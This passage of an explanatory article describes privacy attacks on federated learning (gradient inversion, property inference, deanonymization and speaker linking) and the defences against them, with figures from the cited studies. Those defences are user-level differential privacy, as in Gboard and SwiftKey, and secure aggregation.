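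With so little information, an attacker may recover the right patches but put them in the wrong places. A vision transformer encodes each patch's position in positional embeddings, which normally stay frozen in this kind of fine-tuning. In the attack by Badiya and colleagues, the server adds trainable positional embeddings to every layer. The phones then send back gradients for these embeddings, and those gradients help the attacker put the patches in order.

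The table gives reconstruction quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the average squared error per pixel is ten times smaller. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and CelebA contains faces.

| Photos behind the update | Generator alone | Generator and positional gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 picture | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| Four CIFAR-10 pictures, one step | 12.1 | 21.0 |
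| One CelebA face | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| 16 CIFAR-10 pictures, two to eight steps | 10.8 to 11.0 | 13.1 to 13.6 |

For a single face, the improvement means the typical error per pixel falls from about 26% of the brightness range to about 11%. The last row is closest to what a phone would really send, and the attack does badly there. GradViT, an older attack without a generator, scored about 14 in the same tests, although another measure designed to match human perception favoured the new attack.

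Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the gradients also defeated the attack. On a scale where 1 means an identical image, the similarity of the reconstruction fell from 0.79 to 0.03. Limiting the size of the gradient without adding noise lowered the similarity only to 0.77.

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it openly specifies the model and the phones train it as agreed. Valadi and colleagues would not call it that, because they define an honest server as one that does not change the model to make it leak. But the company that runs the server usually also designs the model. Badiya and colleagues report that the extra embeddings improve the model's performance, so a company could include them for an innocent reason, and a phone's owner could not tell whether the company included them for that reason or to make the model leak.

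The attack in *No More Guessing* is openly malicious, but it recovers records exactly and can prove they are correct. It exploits a fully connected first layer, in which every neuron receives the whole input. If only one record $x$ activates a neuron, the neuron's weight gradient is some number times $x$, and its bias gradient is that same number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$, just as dividing the gradients at the output layer gives the embedding.

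If several records activate the neuron, the division gives a mixture of them. Suppose one person is 30 and earns $40,000, another is 50 and earns $80,000, and they contribute equally. The attacker gets a record of a 40-year-old who earns $60,000, which looks plausible but matches neither person. This kind of blending is easy to see in photos but not in a row of numbers.

To separate the records, the server gives many neurons the same weights but different biases. Each neuron responds only to records on one side of a cut through the data, and all the cuts are parallel. The server can compare neighbouring neurons to study the records between two cuts. *No More Guessing* adds an algebraic test for whether exactly one record lies there. If so, the server recovers it, and otherwise it makes finer cuts in the next round. An earlier attack of this kind recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet pictures from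 one batch in ten rounds, but it could not certify which reconstructions were correct.

The attack works only if each participant sends a single gradient computed on all its data. It also targets a type of first layer that modern photo classifiers rarely have, and Valadi and colleagues cite research showing that participants can detect this kind of tampering. The attack is therefore a greater concern for tables of numbers than for photos. One example of such tables is the patient data in a Swedish hospital project that ended after a regulator raised the risk of gradient inversion.

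### Detecting a trait the model was not meant to learn

An attacker who can't reconstruct a photo may still be able to tell what kind of people are in it. Property inference, as Melis and colleagues developed it in 2018, needs only one fact at a time, so the attacker can train a classifier to find it:

1. The attacker collects some photos of people with a certain trait, such as sunglasses, and some of people without it.
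2. In each round, the attacker downloads the shared model and computes one gradient from a batch of photos with the trait and another from a batch without it.
3. After many rounds, the attacker trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of gradient.
4. The attacker runs the victim's updates through this classifier.

Training the classifier took less than a minute on average. Melis and colleagues tested the attack on Labeled Faces in the Wild with two participants, one of whom was the attacker. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attacker's classifier scores a random batch with the trait higher than a random batch without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1. The table includes the correlation between the trait and the label the shared model was learning.

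| Task of the shared model | Trait | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Black | −0.005 | 1.0 |
| Gender | Asian | −0.018 | 0.93 |
| Gender | Sunglasses | −0.025 | 1.0 |
| Smile | Black | 0.062 | 1.0 |
| Eyewear | Asian | −0.119 | 0.91 |

The first row is the most striking because gender is almost uncorrelated with being black in this dataset, so the attacker could not have worked out race from the gender labels. Melis and colleagues found that the network's early layers had grouped the faces by race, and only the later ones grouped them by gender. The network had learned features that its task did not need, and these affected the updates because each layer's gradient depends on the features that enter it.

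The test was easier than a real attack would be. Half of the victim's batches contained only people with the trait and the other half contained none, whereas most people's photos are more mixed.

Melis and colleagues also used mixed batches to test whether an attacker could detect a particular person in the victim's photos. The shared model was again a gender classifier. For three of the five people tested, the AUC was above 0.8 even when half the photos in a batch showed somebody else. In another test, the attacker could tell when photos of two people entered the training data, disappeared and came back. The attacker needs other photos of the person to train on, which are easy to find for a celebrity or anyone with a public profile.

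A general photo classifier can expose the friends, children and colleagues who appear in its users' photos. They may not own any of the phones or know that the training is taking place, whereas a face verifier exposes its own users, who at least enrolled.

An attacker can make the leak worse by taking part in the training. Melis and colleagues had the attacker train a local copy of the model to recognise the target person as well as gender, then upload the changes. The shared model became better at separating that person's photos from the rest, so the victim's next updates were easier to classify. The attack worked better as the attacker gave more weight to the extra task.

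Two simple defences did little in a test on written reviews, where the attacker tried to tell which region the reviewers came from. Sharing only 10% of the gradients reduced the AUC from 0.93 to 0.84. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, strengthened the attack, raising the AUC from 0.94 to 0.99 as the share switched off grew from 10% to 90%.

### How larger batches and groups dilute the leak

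Melis and colleagues tested membership inference on two classifiers, one that predicted the star rating of healthcare reviews from their text and one that predicted people's gender from the places they had visited. As in FILM, the attacker can get a list of the words or places in each batch from the gradients of the input embeddings. To test whether a particular review was in the training data, the attacker checks whether all its words appear in the list from a single batch.

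The check never misses a review that was in the batch, but a large batch contains so many words that reviews that weren't in it also pass. This lowers precision, the share of positive answers that are correct.

| Reviews per batch | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 92% | 84% | 75% | 66% | 62% |

| Location histories per batch | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
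| Precision | 99% | 98% | 91% | 76% | 62% |

In federated averaging, a phone's update reflects all the data the phone trained on, so this simple check should work worst on people with a lot of data.

Adding participants has a similar effect on property inference if the attacker is one of them and sees only the combined updates. On face photos, the AUC was still about 0.8 with 12 participants but fell as more joined. Some reviewers remained easy to identify even with 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words.

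The attack was also less reliable with federated averaging, where each participant takes many training steps before sending an update. Melis and colleagues looked for four people's faces in groups of up to five participants. They detected two and missed the other two, although the target's photos made up 80% of one participant's data.

Adding participants does not protect against a server that receives each update separately, because the server can train the same kind of classifier and apply it to one phone's update at a time.

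### Recognising a phone by its owner's habits

A company can remove names and device numbers from the updates before processing them, but the updates may still not be anonymous, because people photograph and write about different things. *Understanding and Controlling Deanonymization in Federated Learning* (Orekondy, Oh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a server could use these differences to work out whose phone had sent an update.

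To link anonymous updates to people, the server uses other data it already has from each person, such as public posts or photos from an old account. It simulates a phone that trains on this data and collects the resulting updates. It then trains a small neural network to match these updates to people, and applies the network to the anonymous updates.

Orekondy and colleagues tried this with photo classifiers for everyday objects, a next-word model and a model that predicts the ratings in reviews. The table shows how often the attack's first guess was right. For the "mixed dates" column, they split each person's data at random between the server and the phone. For the "older data" column, the server had only earlier material or, with the smaller photo collection, different albums.

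| Data | People | Chance | Mixed dates | Older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (PIPA) | 53 | 2.0% | 84.7% | 40.0% |
| Photos (OpenImages) | 327 | 0.3% | 51.9% | 31.9% |
| Blog posts | 55 | 1.7% | 50.1% | 47.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 118 | 0.9% | 25.2% | 18.9% |

The "older data" column is more realistic, because a server is unlikely to have photos from the same albums as the phone's. By average precision, which also reflects how highly the attack ranks the right person, the results were 19 to 175 times better than chance. These multiples can be misleading because the highest possible value depends on the size of the group. With 53 people, a perfect attack is only about 53 times better than chance, so the 48-fold result on PIPA is close to perfect. The 175-fold result comes from the group of 327, where the average precision was 54%.

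To check that users' photo-taking habits were responsible, Orekondy and colleagues replaced each PIPA user's photos with random ones from the whole group. The attack then did only 1.5 times better than chance. The photo classifier's last layer, whose class vectors stand for objects, was the most informative. The attack easily recognised one person who had many pictures of ties, televisions and laptops both in their known photos and on their phone. It did poorly on someone whose known photos showed mostly cars and cups while those on the phone showed chairs, ties and umbrellas.

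Even one known photo per person raised the average precision on PIPA to seven times the chance level. The server can also search for a type of person instead of a particular one. Orekondy and colleagues used sample pictures of guitars or handguns to find the phones whose owners had similar photos. But the method makes mistakes. A search for dumbbells also picked out someone with many pictures of bicycles.

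They also applied the kind of attack developed by Melis and colleagues to the updates of a classifier for objects such as chairs. They inferred the gender of people in the photos with 93% accuracy and whether those people wore glasses with 98.5%. One network trained to infer both the owner's identity and such a trait generally did slightly better at both. A server could therefore attach a name to the traits it infers.

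One defence is to make people's data look more alike. Each phone picks a random topic and adds public photos of it to its training data. When each phone added half as many photos as it already had, the attack's average precision on OpenImages fell by 75%, and the classifier remained about as accurate. Random noise worked much worse in these small groups. However, adding photos gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy and slows training.

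These tests involved at most 327 people, and finding one person among millions would be much harder. The attack is also unnecessary if the server can already link an update to an account in another way, as researchers found with Gboard in 2023. The attack matters most where a company relies on removing identifiers to protect its users.

### Voices in speech recognition updates

A speech recogniser is user-agnostic because it has to recognise the same words whoever says them, but its updates can still carry information about the speaker's voice. *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models* (Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a server could tell that two updated models came from the same speaker.

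Each simulated phone adapted a shared model to about four minutes of speech from a TED talk. The server ran 32 minutes of other people's speech through each adapted model and the original, and measured how much a given layer's outputs had changed. Two models that changed in similar ways probably come from the same speaker, and the attack can link them without a recording of that speaker.

The attack's equal error rate, the point where false links and false separations are equally frequent, was 0.86% using the first layer and 20.5% using the last hidden layer. A neural network trained to recognise speakers from these changes reached 1.9% using the fifth layer. For comparison, the best federated voice verifier that Park and Yun tested had an error rate of 11.9%, though on different recordings.

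Two features of the experiment probably helped the attack. The model received a 100-number summary of the speaker's voice along with the sound, and Tomashenko and colleagues suspect this explains the result for the first layer. Each speaker's two models also probably often came from the same talk, with the same microphone, room and topic. The attack can link two updates to one person, but it can identify that person by name only if the server already has the sender's name for one of the updates.

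*Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) describes other early work in which Dang and colleagues used a speech recogniser's gradients to reconstruct features of the sound and identify the speaker from them. They did not recover the recording itself.

Newer speech recognisers also leak information, but unevenly. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) simulated phones that each trained on one sentence. The attacker reduced each block of parameters in the updated model to its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. For Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, this turned 244 million parameters into 1,916 numbers. The attacker then compared those numbers with the averages for groups of people whose traits were known. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

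| Trait | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or foreign accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Speech disorder (dysarthria) or none | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the attack could hardly detect a speaker's sex, which is usually obvious from a recording. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that the models had already trained on many recordings of men and women, so neither caused large errors. An unfamiliar accent causes larger errors and therefore a more distinctive update. For a similar reason, a keyboard leaks unusual words more reliably than common ones.

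They tested this idea by first training Wav2Vec2 on 137 more recordings, covering ten accents. The attack's accuracy fell from at least 90% for each accent to no more than 20%. This suggests that a company could reduce the leak by training on more varied voices before it involves any phones, which should also make the recogniser work better for people with those accents.

But the explanation does not fit all the results. Whisper had trained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages, yet the attack detected foreign accents with 93% accuracy. It is also unclear why updates should reveal age so strongly, since the other two models had trained on audiobooks read by adults. The samples were small, with only 70 men in the age test. Everyone in the tests of age, sex and accent also read the same text, and updates based on many different sentences might reveal less.

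More varied training also protects only the accents it includes. Al-Ali and colleagues tested five accents missing from the extra recordings, and the attack identified Japanese, Polish and Macedonian speakers without error.

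## Hiding a whole user with noise, for keyboards and for faces

User-level differential privacy limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one user, whatever attack someone tries. It adds enough random noise to hide any change that one person's data could have made to the model. Keyboard models still work well with this noise because they learn the same words from thousands of phones. The noise harms face recognisers more because each person's class vector depends mainly on that person's photos.

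### The formal guarantee

At user level, the two training sets $D$ and $D'$ differ in everything that one user contributed, and not just in one photo or sentence. The keyboards described below also use a slightly looser inequality with a second parameter, $\delta$. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and any set $S$ of possible results,

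$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

In the worst case, $\delta$ is the probability that an attacker can identify a given user's data with certainty. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends a $\delta$ much smaller than one divided by the number of users. Google uses $10^{-10}$ for Gboard, so with 10 million users, the expected number exposed this way is 0.001.

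The other parameter, $\varepsilon$, limits what an attacker can infer about everyone else. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice's phone took part in the training. Ignoring $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 means that examining the finished model can raise this estimate to at most 73%. With an $\varepsilon$ of 5 the limit is 99.3%, and with 9 it is 99.99%. By this measure, only small values guarantee much privacy. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, nevertheless describe 10 as reasonable for machine learning and 1 as strong. They cite tests in which researchers attack such models. The results suggest that the models may leak less than the worst case allows.

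Extending a record-level guarantee to cover all of a user's records weakens $\delta$ as well as $\varepsilon$. If each user contributes at most $k$ records, a guarantee of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ for a record becomes $(k\varepsilon,\;ke^{k\varepsilon}\delta)$ for a user. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues with 20 records per user, a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 2 and $\delta$ of $10^{-24}$ become a user-level $\varepsilon$ of 40 and $\delta$ of about 0.000005.

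Two values of $\varepsilon$ are comparable only if their guarantees cover the same kind of change to the data. Some guarantees cover removing a user, and others cover replacing one user with another. If each user contributes a number between −1 and 1, removing someone changes the total by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2. A guarantee for replacement is therefore about twice as strong at the same $\varepsilon$.

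### Clip, add up, add noise

Federated averaging needs only two changes to provide this guarantee. The phones limit the size of their updates, and the server adds noise to the total:

1. Each phone in the round computes its update $\Delta$ as usual.
2. If the update is longer than a fixed limit $C$, the phone shrinks it to that length, which is called clipping.
3. The server adds up the clipped updates.
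4. The server adds a random number to every parameter of the total. These numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $zC$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier.
5. The server divides by the number of phones and applies the result to the model.

The clipped update is

$$\Delta'=\Delta\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\Big).$$

For example, an update of $(3,4)$ has length 5. With $C=1$, the phone sends $(0.6,0.8)$, which points in the same direction but has length 1. Without a limit, a phone with unusual data could move the model arbitrarily far, and no fixed amount of noise would hide the phone's effect.

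Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7 in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. The noise on each parameter of the total therefore has a standard deviation of $7C$, where $C$ is the largest contribution any phone can make. The server then divides the total by 6,500, which reduces the standard deviation to about $0.001C$. This noise hides a change that comes from one phone, but not a change that most phones share.

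This also explains why a large company can offer better privacy. If the number of phones and the noise multiplier both grow 13-fold, the noise in the average stays the same, but each phone is much better hidden. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54 with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. In more than three languages, the model from the larger setting was about as good or slightly better.

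Gboard uses a variant called DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise between rounds so that some of the noise added in one round cancels out in later ones. The standard method needs the server to choose phones at random to give a strong guarantee, but DP-FTRL does not. A real system can't choose at random, because phones take part only when they are charging and on a suitable network. Instead, a timer on each phone limits how often it can contribute.

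The server has to add the noise correctly, so users must trust its operator. The guarantee covers the finished model and every intermediate version that the server sends to phones. It does not stop the server from reading an individual update before adding the noise.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Training takes thousands of rounds, and each round in which a phone takes part reveals a little more about its owner. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, makes this easy to track. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, define it using the privacy loss $Z$, which measures how strongly a result $y$ suggests that the training set was $D$ and not $D'$:

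$$Z=\ln\frac{\Pr[M(D)=y]}{\Pr[M(D')=y]}.$$

A procedure satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for every pair $D$ and $D'$ and every $\alpha>1$,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(\alpha-1)Z}\big]\le\rho\alpha .$$

The left side is the Rényi divergence, which measures how different the two distributions of results are. The condition makes the loss behave roughly like a normal variable with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$, so large losses are very unlikely. A smaller $\rho$ means stronger protection.

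If one user can move a result by at most $s$, normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives

$$\rho=\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With a noise multiplier of 7, the privacy loss from one round is $C^2/(2\times 49C^2)$, or about 0.01. Losses from separate rounds add up, so a phone that took part in ten rounds with independent noise would have a total loss of about 0.1. Gboard's correlated noise leads to a larger loss per round, because noise that later cancels out hides less.

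To convert $\rho$ into the more familiar parameters, Bun and Steinke give

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

For $\rho=0.25$ and $\delta=10^{-10}$, the logarithm is 23.03. The square root of 0.25 × 23.03 is 2.40, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 + 2 × 2.40 = 5.05. This is a safe upper limit, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues obtain 4.49 for the same $\rho$ with a tighter calculation.

### Google's keyboard

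In 2020, Google trained a Spanish next-word model with clipping and noise but without a formal privacy guarantee. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) announced a Spanish model with a formal guarantee of $\rho = 0.81$. To Google's knowledge, it was the first neural network in a real product to be trained directly on user data and announced with such a guarantee.

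By 2023, all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a formal privacy guarantee. Xu, Zhang and colleagues report a $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2 for more than 20 models. They tested the new models on real users, counting how often a suggestion matched the word the user finally entered. The table shows each new model's change from the one it replaced.

| Next-word model | Estimated phones | Most rounds for one phone | $\rho$ | Change in accuracy | Model it replaced |
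|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.2 million | 4 | 0.48 | +12.49% | Based on counts of word sequences |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 8 | 1.86 | +7.82% | Based on counts of word sequences |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3 | 0.45 | +0.29% | Neural, without a guarantee |
| English, US | 13 million | 7 | 1.31 | +0.11% | Neural, without a guarantee |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 13 million | 2 | 0.25 | +0.15% | Neural, without a guarantee |

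The large gains in the first two rows come from switching to neural networks, so they show little about how privacy affects quality. The last three rows are more informative. Adding the guarantee did not make these models noticeably worse, although users chose suggestions from the two US models slightly less often. But these rows compare successive versions of a product, which differ in more than the noise. For example, the new models were first trained on public web text, which in one test shortened later training by about 1,000 rounds.

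The two Portuguese models show how much the number of users matters. If a million phones are available and each round needs 6,500, each phone takes part about once every 153 rounds on average. Google therefore can't limit participation in Portugal as strictly as in Brazil. In Spain, it was able to lengthen the minimum wait between a phone's turns from one day to six, which was the main reason $\rho$ fell from 0.81 to 0.35.

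Each figure covers a single training run. Google trains a separate German model that re-ranks possible words as the user types, with a $\rho$ of 0.89. For a phone that contributed to both German models, the total is 0.48 + 0.89 = 1.37. This corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 12.6 by Bun and Steinke's formula.

Later models have better privacy guarantees. In 2024, Xu and Zhang reported an $\varepsilon$ of 0.994 for a Brazilian Portuguese model. More than 12,000 phones took part in each round, and no phone took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reported that every Gboard production language model trained on user data had a formal guarantee. Daly and colleagues reported a $\rho$ of 0.215 for a 2026 English model.

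### SwiftKey's transformers

Microsoft has used the same kind of protection for its SwiftKey keyboard, though it collects typing data for training instead of training on the phones. Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, first trained small transformers on public text, then fine-tuned them on users' typing with a target $\varepsilon$ of 14 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-8}$. The smaller model has four layers and takes up about 6 megabytes. They measured next-word accuracy on 50,000 sentences kept out of training.

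| Model | Users in the typing data | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 1.9 million | 28.70% | 27.44% |
| 12 layers | 1.9 million | 30.03% | 28.56% |
| 4 layers | 6.8 million | 28.64% | 28.46% |

With the larger dataset, the four-layer model lost 0.18 percentage points to the privacy noise, down from 1.26. Abouelenin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the additional users, though the larger run also used more public text. Unlike the Gboard tests, these tests compare the same model with and without noise, so they are better evidence that a keyboard can protect privacy with very little loss in performance.

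The guarantee is less clear. Some users had about 67,000 sentences, while others had only 20. To make better use of the data, Abouelenin and colleagues gave every sentence the same chance of selection but allowed each user only one sentence per batch. With batches of about 64,000 from 280 million sentences, a user with 67,000 sentences would appear in nearly every batch, and a user with 20 in about one batch in 200. The privacy calculation they describe uses a sampling rate equal to the batch size divided by the dataset size. If the 14 comes from that calculation, it understates the privacy loss of the heaviest users.

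A model with generic outputs may still tolerate noise poorly. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a classifier for ImageNet photos that was right 32.4% of the time at an $\varepsilon$ of 8, compared with 76.8% without privacy. That was the best such result in 2023 for training without extra data, even though it protected only single photos. Keyboard models do better partly because they are small, can start from public text and have millions of users.

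### Why every new face adds noise

A keyboard company can improve privacy by recruiting more phones, because the model stays the same size. But a face recogniser trained with softmax grows with each new person, who adds a class vector. *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xu, Collins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ResNet-50, a common image network with 23.77 million parameters. If each embedding has 128 numbers, 10 million people add another 1.28 billion.

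The server has to add noise to all of them. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ parameters has a typical total length of $\sigma\sqrt d$. Including the class vectors therefore multiplies the length of the noise by

$$\sqrt{\frac{23.77+1280}{23.77}}\approx 7.4 .$$

The signal does not grow to match, because clipping still limits each person's whole update to length $C$. The class vectors use some of that length, leaving less for the rest of the network.

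The noise damages the class vectors most. Thousands of phones can contribute to the class vector for "the" in a single round, and their contributions add up, but Alice's class vector gets its useful signal almost entirely from Alice. Her contribution has a length of at most $C$, even if her whole update goes into that vector. With a noise multiplier of 7, the noise on its 128 numbers has a typical length of $7C\sqrt{128}$, or about $79C$.

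The guarantee requires the published model to look almost the same with or without Alice, and a class vector that described her face would break it. Better engineering therefore cannot provide both accurate class vectors for individual people and a strong user-level guarantee for everything published.

### Throwing the class vectors away

After training, a verifier needs only the shared network and not the participants' class vectors. Xu, Collins and colleagues built a method called DP-FedEmb around this fact:

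1. The server picks people at random and puts them into groups of 32.
2. Each group receives the shared network and gets 32 new, random class vectors.
3. The server trains both on the group's photos. The class vectors learn 100 times faster than the network because they start from scratch.
4. The server discards the class vectors and clips the group's change to the shared network.
5. It adds up the changes from 64 groups, adds noise and updates the shared network.

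Each person is in only one group per round, so replacing someone changes at most one clipped contribution. The noise now covers 23.77 million parameters however many people take part. The company also publishes no class vectors, so an attacker using the GAN attack has no class to target.

The groups are essential when each person has photos only of themselves. With a single class, softmax always gives it a probability of 1, so the gradient $p-1$ is zero and the network learns nothing. But forming a group means combining several people's photos, so the method needs the data in a data centre. Xu, Collins and colleagues suggest that it could run on separate devices if each had photos of several people. The version they tested protects people from anyone who obtains the finished network, but not from the company that holds their photos.

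They tested it on 9,047 computer-generated people and report that real faces led to very similar conclusions. The table shows recall, the share of genuine pairs that the recogniser accepted when its threshold let through 0.1% of impostors.

| Training method | Recall | $\varepsilon$, extrapolated to 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on one server | 75.5% | No guarantee |
| Noise on the network and the class vectors | 72.4% | 5.62 |
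| DP-FedEmb | 72.4% | 3.90 |

The guarantee in the last row covers replacing a person, so it is stronger than the same $\varepsilon$ would be for Gboard. But the 3.90 is for a hypothetical run, not the one that trained the model. The real run used 2,048 people per round and a noise multiplier of 0.02. By Bun and Steinke's formula, one round with so little noise has a $\rho$ of at least 1,250 for anyone who takes part, which is practically no protection. The hypothetical run has 64 times as many people per round, 64 times the noise multiplier and 10 million people to choose from. It assumes that recall would not fall, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues found for keyboards.

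When Xu, Collins and colleagues calculated a guarantee without extrapolating, recall was much worse, at 19.8% with 98,960 people and an $\varepsilon$ of 24.86. Adding noise to the class vectors as well reduced it to 13.4%. DP-FedEmb was clearly the better method, but neither model would be accurate enough to unlock a phone.

The comparison with ordinary training also understates the effect of the noise. Without noise, DP-FedEmb reached 79.1% on a separate set of test faces, more than ordinary training did. Noise reduced this to 72.6%, a loss of 6.5 percentage points. The 9,047 class vectors added only 1.16 million parameters, so the experiment did not test the problem of 1.28 billion parameters, where discarding the vectors should help more.

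The guarantee also covers only training. A phone that uses the finished network to recognise its owner must still store a reference embedding of the owner's face, and the noise does not protect that embedding.

### When a friend appears on many phones

In the DP-FedEmb experiments, every user had photos only of themselves, so hiding a user also hid a face. Real photo libraries include other people. Suppose Bob appears in photos on five people's phones, and a company uses those photos to train a classifier with a user-level guarantee. The guarantee covers removing any one phone's data, but removing Bob would change the data on all five.

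Bun and Steinke prove that a guarantee of $\rho$ for one user becomes $k^2\rho$ for a group of $k$. With normal noise, the square arises because five phones together can move the total five times as far as one, and $\rho$ grows with the square of that distance. The table starts with a $\rho$ of 0.25, the value for Gboard's US English model with secure aggregation, and keeps $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$.

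| Phones with photos of Bob | $\rho$ for Bob | $\varepsilon$ for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 5.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 30.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 73.0 |

If Bob has five phones, the guarantee puts almost no limit on what someone could learn about him. The company would need to add five times as much noise to protect him as well as it protects someone with one phone. It could keep the model just as accurate by using five times as many phones per round, if it had enough of them.

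The table does not mean that the model will reveal Bob's face. The calculation allows for everything on all five phones to change, but Bob may appear in only a few photos on each. Learning his features would also do little to help a classifier recognize chairs and dogs. But any protection he has comes mostly from these circumstances, not from the guarantee.

The same problem affects someone who types on both a phone and a tablet, because Gboard's guarantee applies to each device separately. By the calculation above, a $\rho$ of 0.25 becomes 1 if both devices take part. Messages can also contain other people's secrets. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice writing to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the system counts the message only as Alice's, Bob's guarantee does not cover it.

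Their solution is to list everyone each message may concern and count the message as data from all of them. Two training sets then count as neighbours if they differ only in the messages that involve one person. Before training, the company selects messages so that nobody appears in more than a fixed number of them. Suppose the limit is two and the messages are between Alice and Bob, Bob and Carol, Bob and Dan, and Carol and Dan. A simple method takes each message in turn and keeps it if that puts nobody over the limit. It keeps the first two, skips the third because Bob already appears twice, and keeps the fourth.

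Ganesh and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers, treating each paper's authors as the people it concerns. With a limit of two papers per author, the simple method kept 370,019 abstracts, or about 22%. This was nearly 99% of the largest possible selection, so a better method could have kept few more. The selection favoured papers with few authors, which made the resulting model worse than one trained on a random selection of the same size.

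Unlike emails, which list their senders and recipients, photos don't list the people in them. Ganesh and colleagues note that it may be hard to find out who appears in images with faces. They suggest assuming that each person contributes only a limited number of examples, or counting each image as one person's data. To protect Bob by counting how often he appears across everyone's phones, a company would have to recognise his face on each one, even if it were training a classifier for everyday objects that doesn't otherwise need face recognition.

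## Hiding individual updates, and keeping personal parts on the phone

Gboard's server adds privacy noise only after the phones' updates arrive, so the operator could read them first. Secure aggregation prevents this by giving the server only the sum of many updates. The sum hides more when more phones change the same parameters. It hides little about Alice's class vector, which depends mainly on her phone, so parameters that personal are safer if they never leave the phone.

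### Masks that cancel out

In secure aggregation, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Each phone's message then looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds all the messages.

Suppose Alice's, Bob's and Carol's phones each have a whole number from 0 to 99 to send, and sums wrap around at 100, so 126 becomes 26. Alice and Bob share the mask 41, Alice and Carol share 73, and Bob and Carol share 58.

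| Phone | True value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 12 | +41 +73 | 26 |
| Bob | 30 | −41 +58 | 47 |
| Carol | 25 | −73 −58 | 94 |

The messages add up to 167, which wraps around to 67, the true total. Alice's message of 26 reveals nothing by itself, because with random masks it could equally well stand for any number from 0 to 99. A real update has millions of parameters, and the phones round each one to a whole number and use a separate mask for it. Each pair of phones only has to agree on a short secret seed, from which both compute the same long list of masks.

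Phones often lose their connection, which leaves some masks uncancelled. If Carol's phone disconnects before sending anything, the server gets 26 + 47 = 73 instead of 42. To prepare for this, each phone splits the secret behind its masks into pieces and gives one to every other phone. Recovering the secret takes a minimum number of pieces, and any smaller set reveals nothing about it. The server can then collect Carol's pieces from the phones still connected and remove the leftover masks.

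This creates a new danger, because Carol's message may only be late. If it arrives once the server has her masks, the server can turn her 94 back into 25. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* solves this with an extra mask that each phone chooses alone and also splits into pieces. The other phones will help the server remove either a phone's shared masks or its extra one, but never both.

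The protection adds a fairly small load to each phone. With 1,024 phones and about a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of phones, and 6,500 phones form about 21 million pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version, SecAgg+, in which each phone shares masks with only some of the others. This reduces the server's communication from roughly the square of the number of phones, $N^2$, to $N\log N$.

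### What the server must not do

Removing the masks requires more than half of the phones to cooperate if the server follows the procedure, two thirds if it might lie about which phones dropped out, and four fifths if it can also read the memory of some phones. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), a fuller version of the protocol stays secure even if an attacker controls up to a third of the phones and sees everything on the server.

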